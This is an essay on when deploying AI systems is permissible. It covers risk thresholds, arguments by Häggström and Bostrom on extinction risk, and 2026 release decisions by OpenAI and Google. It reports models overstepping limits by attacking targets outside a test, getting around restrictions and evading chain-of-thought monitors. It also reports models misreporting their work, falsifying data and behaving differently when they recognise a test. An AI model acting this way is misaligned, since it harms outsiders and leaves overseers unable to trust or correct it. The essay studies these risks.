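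Even if the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit, someone else may be deciding for her. An oncologist might think that a wrong judgement is nine times as bad as a right one is good, which makes her threshold 90 per cent, and delegate to a system that she considers 92 per cent likely to be aligned. A more cautious patient might put the ratio at 19 to 1, which makes the threshold 95 per cent. The oncologist would have calculated correctly, but with her own values when she should have used the patient's.

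Conversely, an irrational choice can be permissible. A man with no dependants who lets a dubious AI system invest his savings may be making a foolish bet, but he doesn't wrong anyone else.

The difference between rational and permissible reliance also affects how much influence to give the AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need the treatment and the hospital is 80 per cent sure that the AI is aligned. The trust point has an expected value of 0.18 per patient, but if the AI is misaligned, it could cause 300 people to undergo a risky treatment they don't need. If the hospital lets the AI single out only 100 patients, the expected value falls to 0.06 and at most 100 people can be harmed. A hospital that considers only expected payoffs would reject this limit, but one that thinks it owes each patient protection from needless treatment could reasonably accept it,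 even though fewer patients who need the treatment would get it.

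## Does the answer change with scale or with catastrophic harm?

When a hundred oncologists judge 100,000 patients, many of their mistakes are individual. A doctor who is tired or misremembers a guideline may misjudge a patient whom a colleague would have judged correctly. An AI system has the same weaknesses with every patient. If an update introduces a fault, every clinic in the network has it by the next morning. Doctors can share errors too, since thousands of them may follow the same bad guideline for years, but errors spread much more easily through software.

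### Scattered errors and a shared fault

Two hypothetical systems, each used for 100,000 patients, could have the same expected number of errors, 1,000, but differ greatly in how much that number could vary. In the first, each patient independently has a 1 per cent chance of being misjudged. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The second has a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that would make it misjudge every patient, and otherwise it misjudges nobody. Its standard deviation is about 9,950.

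With *H* again standing for the badness of a wrong judgement, the main theories of risk compare the systems as follows:

| Theory | What matters | Scattered errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Expected total harm | 1,000*H* | 1,000*H* |
| Rights that can give way | Burden on each patient | 0.01*H* | 0.01*H* |
| Fair exchange of risks | Each patient's expected harm, set against her benefit | 0.01*H* | 0.01*H* |
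| Ex ante contractualism | Strongest complaint, judged by prospects | 0.01*H* | 0.01*H* |
| Ex post contractualism | Strongest complaint, judged by foreseeable harm | *H* | 0.01*H* |
| Domination | Whether someone can impose the risk at will | Depends on who controls the system | Depends on who controls the system |

The numbers alone distinguish the systems only under ex post contractualism, where, as with the quick system, the objections are weaker when errors cluster. But a hospital has good reasons to fear the shared fault more. It might find and treat most of 1,000 misjudged patients in time, but it could not do this for 100,000, so each error caused by the shared fault would probably do more harm. A net-benefit test can account for this by giving the larger disaster a worse value. The hospital might also be able to compensate 1,000 patients but go bankrupt trying to compensate 100,000.

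Testing is also less informative when errors share a cause. A trial on 1,000 patients would reveal about ten scattered errors, but it would reveal none from a shared fault that appeared only after the hospital bought a new kind of scanner.

The hospital could use two unrelated systems, each for half its patients. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing completely, the expected number of errors would still be 1,000. The chance of misjudging every patient would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of misjudging at least half of them would rise from 1 in 100 to almost 2 in 100. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst disaster should therefore prefer two systems, while a single system is better if the main aim is for nobody to be hurt.

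### Whose caution should a machine copy?

A cautious person might take £100 for certain over an even chance of £300, although the gamble pays more on average. AI designers usually try to build systems that maximise the expected value of a score for how well the systems achieve their goals, which makes the systems neutral about risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether they should be neutral about risk when their choices endanger people.

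She calls an artificial agent a moral proxy because it acts on behalf of people and cannot yet bear moral responsibility itself. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear whom the agent acts for. It could stand in for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control the choices of many machines at once.

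In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky rescue saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that choosing it would be neither irrational nor immoral.

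Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution looks unreasonable for the designer. So a machine that stands in for the coordinator may need to be cautious, while one that stands in for the designer should be neutral about risk.

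Thoma argues that a machine cannot follow both perspectives when they conflict, and that each has drawbacks. Copying individuals' caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Risk neutrality will sometimes produce decisions that people would reject even after careful thought, and it gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

The designer's argument depends on Thoma's assumption that the 100 cases are independent. Suppose instead that every risky rescue depends on the same untested equipment, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere. Always choosing the risky rescue would then give an even chance of saving 300 people or none, while always choosing the safe one would save 100 for certain. Repeating the gamble would increase the stakes without evening out the risk. A designer should therefore be risk-neutral about independent errors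 but has as much reason as the coordinator to be cautious about a shared fault.

The problem also affects whose permission matters. If a machine acts for its user, it seems natural to let the user choose how cautious it is, and Thoma thinks that respect for reasonable disagreement supports this. But in Thoma's other main example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. The passenger is safe either way, so the passenger's permission does little to justify the risk to the others.

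If the car acts for its designer, the buyer's agreement is not enough either, because she cannot approve a policy for the whole fleet on behalf of everyone who uses the road. A public body accountable to road users has a better claim to approve it. Similarly, a patient can choose for herself between a doctor and the hospital's system, but it isn't up to her whether the whole network depends on one supplier.

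### Häggström's argument about risking everything

Some harms could reach people who never use the system. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the extreme case, in which AI kills everyone. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet public when he wrote. Unlike Altman, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. The possible benefits of AI are much greater than saving five minutes, but the possible losses are also much greater than the deaths of everyone in one car.

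His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is possible to build machines that are vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, and developers may do so fairly soon.
2. Unless developers make sure that such a machine's goals fit human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense.
3. So building ever more capable AI without solving this problem risks ending humanity.
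4. The risk is far above any acceptable level, and developers have the burden of showing otherwise before they deploy.
5. Their tests cannot show this.
6. The people at risk have not agreed to it, even collectively.
7. So it is impermissible for the leading companies to continue as they are.

Häggström accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how soon such machines will arrive. He supports the second premise with theoretical arguments that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and with experiments in which current systems misbehave despite their developers' efforts. The experiments show that developers do not fully control what their systems pursue, but they are weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

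He gives three reasons against the tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. A system that recognises a test might hide its abilities or intentions. The staff who test a dangerously persuasive system are already exposed to it.

The taxi comparison is inexact because Häggström puts the current risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" without deriving that figure for a single release. GPT-5's release did not end civilisation, but this does little to show that the release was permissible. A driver who clears the bridge has still gambled with his passengers' lives. Häggström makes the same point about the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, but those in charge went ahead without being sure.

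### Deaths from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400, because everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

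(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

People's interests conflict in ways that the average does not show. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain from the gamble at any risk below 80 per cent, but someone with 70 years left would gain only below about 22 per cent. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. He also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off, which he thinks would usually favour an earlier launch.

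A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the option of waiting while the technology gets safer. If superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million preventable deaths, or 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. Even on that generous assumption, the delay would save more of the people alive today, on average, if it reduced the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's later models include safety progress, and in many of them the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

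Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, neglects what they want, and says nothing about their consent. Many people care whether humanity continues after them, and would refuse a large risk of extinction even for a much longer life. Bostrom deliberately sets future generations aside and says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. But the objection about consent weakens the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just to increase her life expectancy.

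Since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would be much more legitimate than a decision by a few companies, although the majority could still risk the lives of people who would rather wait.

### Disputed probabilities

Häggström admits that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In a reply on his blog, he declines to calculate one because he thinks no model of a world with superintelligence could be precise enough. He also warns readers there not to infer that the probability is low. The warning is fair, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the probability is high either.

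Whether disagreement about the size of the risk matters depends on how much risk is acceptable. People who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and at 20 per cent disagree widely, but both should object to deployment if the most they would accept is one in a million. Someone who puts it at one in a billion may reasonably dismiss the objection. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss at that probability is eight lives, which is lower than the toll of many ordinary products.

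It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, since they choose to impose the risk and know the most about their systems. But if no test could show that the risk is small enough, demanding such proof amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

### If somebody else will build it anyway

A developer might reply that stopping would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, uses a related argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, which sets out how it intends to manage catastrophic risks. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new policy says that the total risk from all developers is what matters. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections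 would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The claim that one developer makes no difference is a poor defence. If rivals would soon release an equally dangerous system, a developer's own release adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit, because the public would get a similar product anyway. Every developer can make the same claim, so they could all release systems that none of them could justify releasing alone. Häggström compares this to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. He says it helps explain what companies do but does not excuse it.

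Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a careful developer's withdrawal could make the world less safe. Suppose rivals alone would create a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the careful developer's research would reduce this to 8 per cent. Withdrawing would then increase the danger. But if the developer's presence also made its rivals hurry, the risk might rise to 12 per cent instead. A company that profits from staying in the race is badly placed to judge which is true. The belief that AI would be safer in one's own hands has also helped to create new competitors. Häggström notes that distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI.

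*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports another justification for the new policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a real problem, but letting outsiders make the declaration might also solve it.

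### No chance to put things right

A hospital can pay the patients it harms and fix its software afterwards, which helps justify ordinary risks. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, to hold the developer to account, or to fix the system. A developer could pay people in advance, for instance by giving everyone a share of its profits, but those who thought the payment too low could not refuse the risk.

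Judgements about trustworthiness therefore matter more here than in the hospital. Good results with new patients could largely replace the review board's doubts as evidence, but nobody can deploy a system to measure how often it causes extinction. If a system deceives its testers or pursues goals its developers did not intend, that is still some of the best available evidence about the danger.

### A limit on catastrophic risk

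These features support a precautionary threshold, a rule that forbids any act whose chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe exceeds a set level, whatever the act's benefits. With ordinary risks, people can discover that they were too optimistic and change course. A threshold protects them when they could not correct the mistake. It also prevents a developer from justifying almost any danger by imagining a large enough benefit.

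The threshold for acceptable risk cannot be zero, since, as Häggström observes, even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves very serious weight. But he does not treat that calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

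The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.03 per cent. If the risks all depended on the same uncertain fact, such as whether a widely used safety method works, the total would grow more slowly, but the threshold should still apply to the whole series.

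The standard objection to precaution is that it can forbid every option. Suppose a rule forbids any option with more than a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If continuing to develop AI carries a 3 per cent risk and stopping carries a 2 per cent risk from other causes, the rule forbids both. Aaronson accepts a 2 per cent risk partly because other dangers could also destroy humanity and AI might help to prevent them. Bostrom likewise argues that no path is safe, because a pause could drive research underground or into the military, and enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control.

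One could amend the rule so that people must choose an option below the threshold if there is one, and otherwise the option with the lowest risk of catastrophe. This always leaves something permissible, and in the example it favours stopping. But it would require stopping even if that reduced the risk only from 2.01 to 2 per cent and meant giving up cures for millions of people. To avoid this, the rule could let large benefits justify small differences in risk whenever no option is below the threshold. Someone would then have to decide how small a difference must be, and estimates of catastrophic risk are too rough to show whether a difference of 0.01 percentage points exists.

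## How have developers and governments decided?

In September 2026, OpenAI released one version of its Astra model and withheld the next, while Google offered its newest model only to vetted organisations. All three are general-purpose systems that can write software and operate other programs, so they could harm people who have never used them. Both companies had to decide how much of that risk to accept, or whether the model could be trusted at all.

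### GPT-6 Astra, released with limits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and chooses safeguards to match. Astra was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

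Under the rating, OpenAI could release the model with stronger safeguards. It at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. These measures mostly protect outsiders. If someone used Astra to break into a hospital's network, the patients would suffer even if the hospital had never bought anything from OpenAI.

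Astra might also do harm that nobody asked for. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra overstepped its limits less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra's contained less evidence of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes escaped detection. OpenAI said it was still confident in releasing Astra because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

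That argument compares Astra with Sol, not with a fixed limit on risk. The comparison makes sense if people who could not get Astra would use Sol instead, but it doesn't show that either model is safe enough. A model that does harmful things at a lower rate can also do more of them in total if people use it more. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol as ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. At those rates, Astra would take more such actions than Sol if people gave it more than about 2.15 times as many tasks. OpenAI warns that the simulation, which used its employees' past tasks, does not directly measure safety outside the company.

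### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's model Astra before its release. It simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. So OpenAI knew about this behaviour when it released the model.

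On 28 September, AISI published a comparison with earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. This ranking is the reverse of the one in OpenAI's own tests:

| Who ran the test and what it measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
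|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: trying to get round a warning or barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: unwanted outcomes in office tasks, with the usual rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI: completing an attack on a target outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

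AISI measured the 29.2 per cent with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, so the figure is not the chance that the public version of Astra will attack somebody. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was in danger. Completing an attack also takes skill, which may explain part of the gap between models, although AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds more often. The rise from 60 in 499 to 29.2 per cent may reflect changes in the test, so the comparison between models is more informative.

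The comparison weakens OpenAI's reason for releasing Astra, because whether Astra respects restrictions better than Sol evidently depends on the situation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

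In a separate incident, AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its classifiers off. The people affected had not agreed to the deployment of these models or to the test.

AISI's later results support OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra's cyber functions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Again the models' safeguards were off, and the network had no security staff to respond. A configuration mistake also gave the models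 a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

But if the underlying model is this capable, safety depends heavily on the safeguards that the tests switched off. Developers also have to act quickly when monitoring raises an alert. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and later resumed it with their internet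 access cut off.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding tasks without help and less likely to give up when they became hard. But it was worse at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting what it had done. The model also sometimes went ahead without asking and tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

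Users would have borne much of this risk, because someone who is told the model has checked every figure in a spreadsheet has little reason to recheck them. Outsiders would have been at risk too, since a model that uses tools without permission can change or expose other people's data.

Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to applying a standard of trust. OpenAI complained that the model did not do what its users wanted and misinformed them about it. This resembles the alignment condition that Manzini and colleagues place on justified trust in an assistant. The complaint concerns a performance failure, since nobody at OpenAI objected that the model lacked goodwill. Honest reporting also matters to people who rely on a system without trusting it, because they cannot judge how much to rely on it if its reports of its own work are false.

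Jain's explanation leaves it unclear how strict the standard was. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying both that safety involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The trade-off is that a model trained to stop and ask may give up too easily, while a persistent one may overstep its limits. Overstepping could be a reason against release that enough benefits could outweigh, or the bar could be a minimum that no gain in persistence can make up for missing. OpenAI could hold both views by weighing gains and losses only above a minimum, but Jain doesn't specify that minimum in either remark.

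Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public but launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

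OpenAI withheld one model partly because it misreported its work, then released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, that was worse in this respect than the version already on sale. Astra's misreporting may have been much less serious than the withheld model's. But unless OpenAI publishes the limit it used, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra stayed within the same limit or OpenAI relaxed it.

### Gemini 4 Argon, restricted for thirteen days

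Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and did not report that it had failed any standard. The company worried that people would misuse the model's skill at finding security flaws. In early tests, Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and the flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google therefore gave Argon first to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme, and intended to use their feedback to improve the safeguards before offering it more widely. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted the organisations, admitted only approved teams and prohibited them from sharing or reselling access.

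The vetting assessed the people who would use Argon. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang could get the same information from the model, but only the gang would use it to steal patients' records. Giving defenders a head start reduces this risk if they repair the flaws before others can find them. But a small clinic without a security team would depend on somebody else to repair them.

Google has since lifted the restriction. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals separately with misuse and loss of control, and covers outside testing and the model's awareness of being tested. Google asked how much harm the model might do with safeguards in place, so its standard was acceptable risk.

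### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike the hospital's diagnostic system, a language model can sometimes distinguish a trial from ordinary use, and it may behave better when it identifies a situation as a trial. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 50.6 per cent of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

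Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one that does not recognise the test passes 10 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50 to about 9 per cent. If an unsafe model has an even chance of recognising the test and always passes when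 it does, it passes 55 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 35 per cent. If an unsafe model always recognises the test, that chance stays at 50 per cent after a pass.

OpenAI tried to allow for this by leaving out every coding task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the tasks in which the models mentioned a test do not explain its advantage. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When told to follow a rule there, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. The better a model is at this, the less can be inferred from its not mentioning a test.

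A failed test can also be less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that is willing to attack simulated targets is safe only if it never mistakes a real target for a simulated one.

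Even someone who cares only about risk needs to know whether a model is honest, because evidence that it hides its reasoning or misreports its work is a reason to trust its test results less.

### What laws and policies require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 keeps some of the language of the 2019 guidelines, and Article 1 names "trustworthy" AI among its aims. But Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as those that sort job applicants, sets a standard of acceptable risk. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible through design. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test their systems against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, and consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

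Article 9 does not give a figure for acceptable risk or specify whether benefits to some people can justify risks to others. One provider could add up gains and losses across all patients, another could check whether each group of patients gained, and both could claim to have judged the risk acceptable. The duties are not yet in force, as an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other articles cover general-purpose models like Astra and Argon and require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.

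The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness, and states that they can conflict. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each organisation has to decide how much it will tolerate. In effect, lacking one of these characteristics counts against deploying a system but does not always rule it out.

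The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. This definition suits a company risking its own money better than it suits a hospital, because a hospital's readiness to bear a risk is no reason for its patients to bear it. The framework does set a limit: if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks.

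Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes the limit depend partly on competitors. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and may continue if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. It could hold back a model when it is well ahead but release an equally dangerous one when a competitor is close behind. Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead, a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own model any less dangerous to the people it puts at risk. Like OpenAI when it compared Astra with Sol, Anthropic judges a model against what people would otherwise have, which may itself be too dangerous.

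### Whether developers should judge their own risks

Critics object that OpenAI designs most of the tests, runs them, interprets the results and profits from a release. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the model's weaknesses plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they are needed most. Even an honest developer may set the limit on acceptable risk too high when other people will suffer most of the harm. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination, outsiders who cannot contest the developer's decision depend on its goodwill.

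Developers can reply that they know their models best and can find faults before anyone else has access. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests the day before its annual developer conference, when it had strong commercial reasons to launch. It also let AISI and Apollo test GPT-6 Astra and published unflattering results. Google took part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Reporter.gr, said that safe development starts with what companies do, but that governments should help set strong standards for the whole industry.

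The reply shows that a developer can make a costly decision against its own product, but not how often developers fail to do so, because outsiders rarely learn about faults that a company overlooks or keeps to itself. AISI's results are good evidence for outside testing, since they revealed a situation in which Astra behaved worse than Sol, after OpenAI had based its confidence on Astra behaving better. But outside testers are limited to what the developer gives them. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. And although AISI reported Astra's attacks before the launch, OpenAI still decided whether the risk to everyone else was acceptable.

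## What must an account of permissible deployment specify?

The European AI Act's test of acceptable risk leaves open what to compare a risk with, whose risk counts most and how certain the provider has to be. A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic system needs answers to all three questions.

### Ethical risk as a failure of responsibility

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, provide part of what an account of permissible deployment must specify by defining an ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system or be affected by its use. To find out who owes what to whom, Douglas and colleagues use Hansson's questions about who decides on a risk, who benefits and who bears it.

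Douglas and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi, and conclude that the company that built it dominates other road users but not the passenger. The passenger depends on the company, but she chose to ride and the company has to answer to her. Other road users also depend on the company, and they can do little to keep its cars off their streets except campaign for a ban.

The definition covers wrongs that do no harm. A reckless driver who hits nobody has still failed in a duty, and so has a hospital that hides its system's error rate from patients whose results all happen to be correct. The definition also focuses on people, since Douglas and colleagues assume that only people have ethical responsibilities.

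But the definition doesn't specify what those responsibilities are. The review board cannot apply it without first deciding whether the hospital fails its patients by using a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, which is the very question the board wants answered. On this account, if everyone does their duty and 200 patients are still worse off because of the switch, there was no ethical risk, although the hospital had a great deal to justify. Douglas and colleagues also make moral liability depend on blame, so the 200 patients would have no claim to compensation for errors that nobody could have foreseen, whereas a no-fault scheme would pay them.

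### What to compare deployment with

The hospital argues that it should switch to the AI system because its doctors make five times as many errors. Suppose a supplier announces another system that would misjudge only 500 patients in 100,000 and could be ready in six months. If the patients could safely wait, the hospital should wait, because today's system would make twice as many errors as the new one. The new option changes whether the hospital should deploy today's system, even though that system is no worse than before.

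Cancer patients usually can't wait that long, so the doctors would have to judge them in the meantime. Suppose the network makes 100,000 judgements a year, spread evenly, and plans for ten years:

| What the hospital does | Errors over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keeps the doctors throughout | 50,000 |
| Uses today's system throughout | 10,000 |
| Keeps the doctors for six months, then uses the better system | 7,250 |
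| Uses today's system for six months, then the better one | 5,250 |

If buying today's system would tie the hospital to it for ten years, the hospital should keep using its doctors for another six months and wait for the better system. If it can cancel the contract, it should deploy today's system now and replace it later. The choice also depends heavily on whether the supplier delivers on time, because if the better system took more than about 13 months to arrive, the patients would have been better off with the ten-year contract.

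A deployment can be impermissible even if it is better than doing nothing and doing nothing would have been permissible, as a puzzle by Joe Horton shows. Someone can save two children from death, but only by sacrificing both arms. The sacrifice is so great that it seems permissible to save neither. But it seems wrong to make the sacrifice and save only one child, since saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Similarly, a charity with no duty to open a clinic might wrong its patients by opening one with a poor diagnostic system when a better system costs the same.

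Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, argues that it doesn't follow from someone's refusal to save both children that they should save neither. A person who is not going to save both has a conditional permission to save one, although saving only one is still wrong.

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they assess marginal risk, the difference a new model makes to the danger. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that already contains the most dangerous models.

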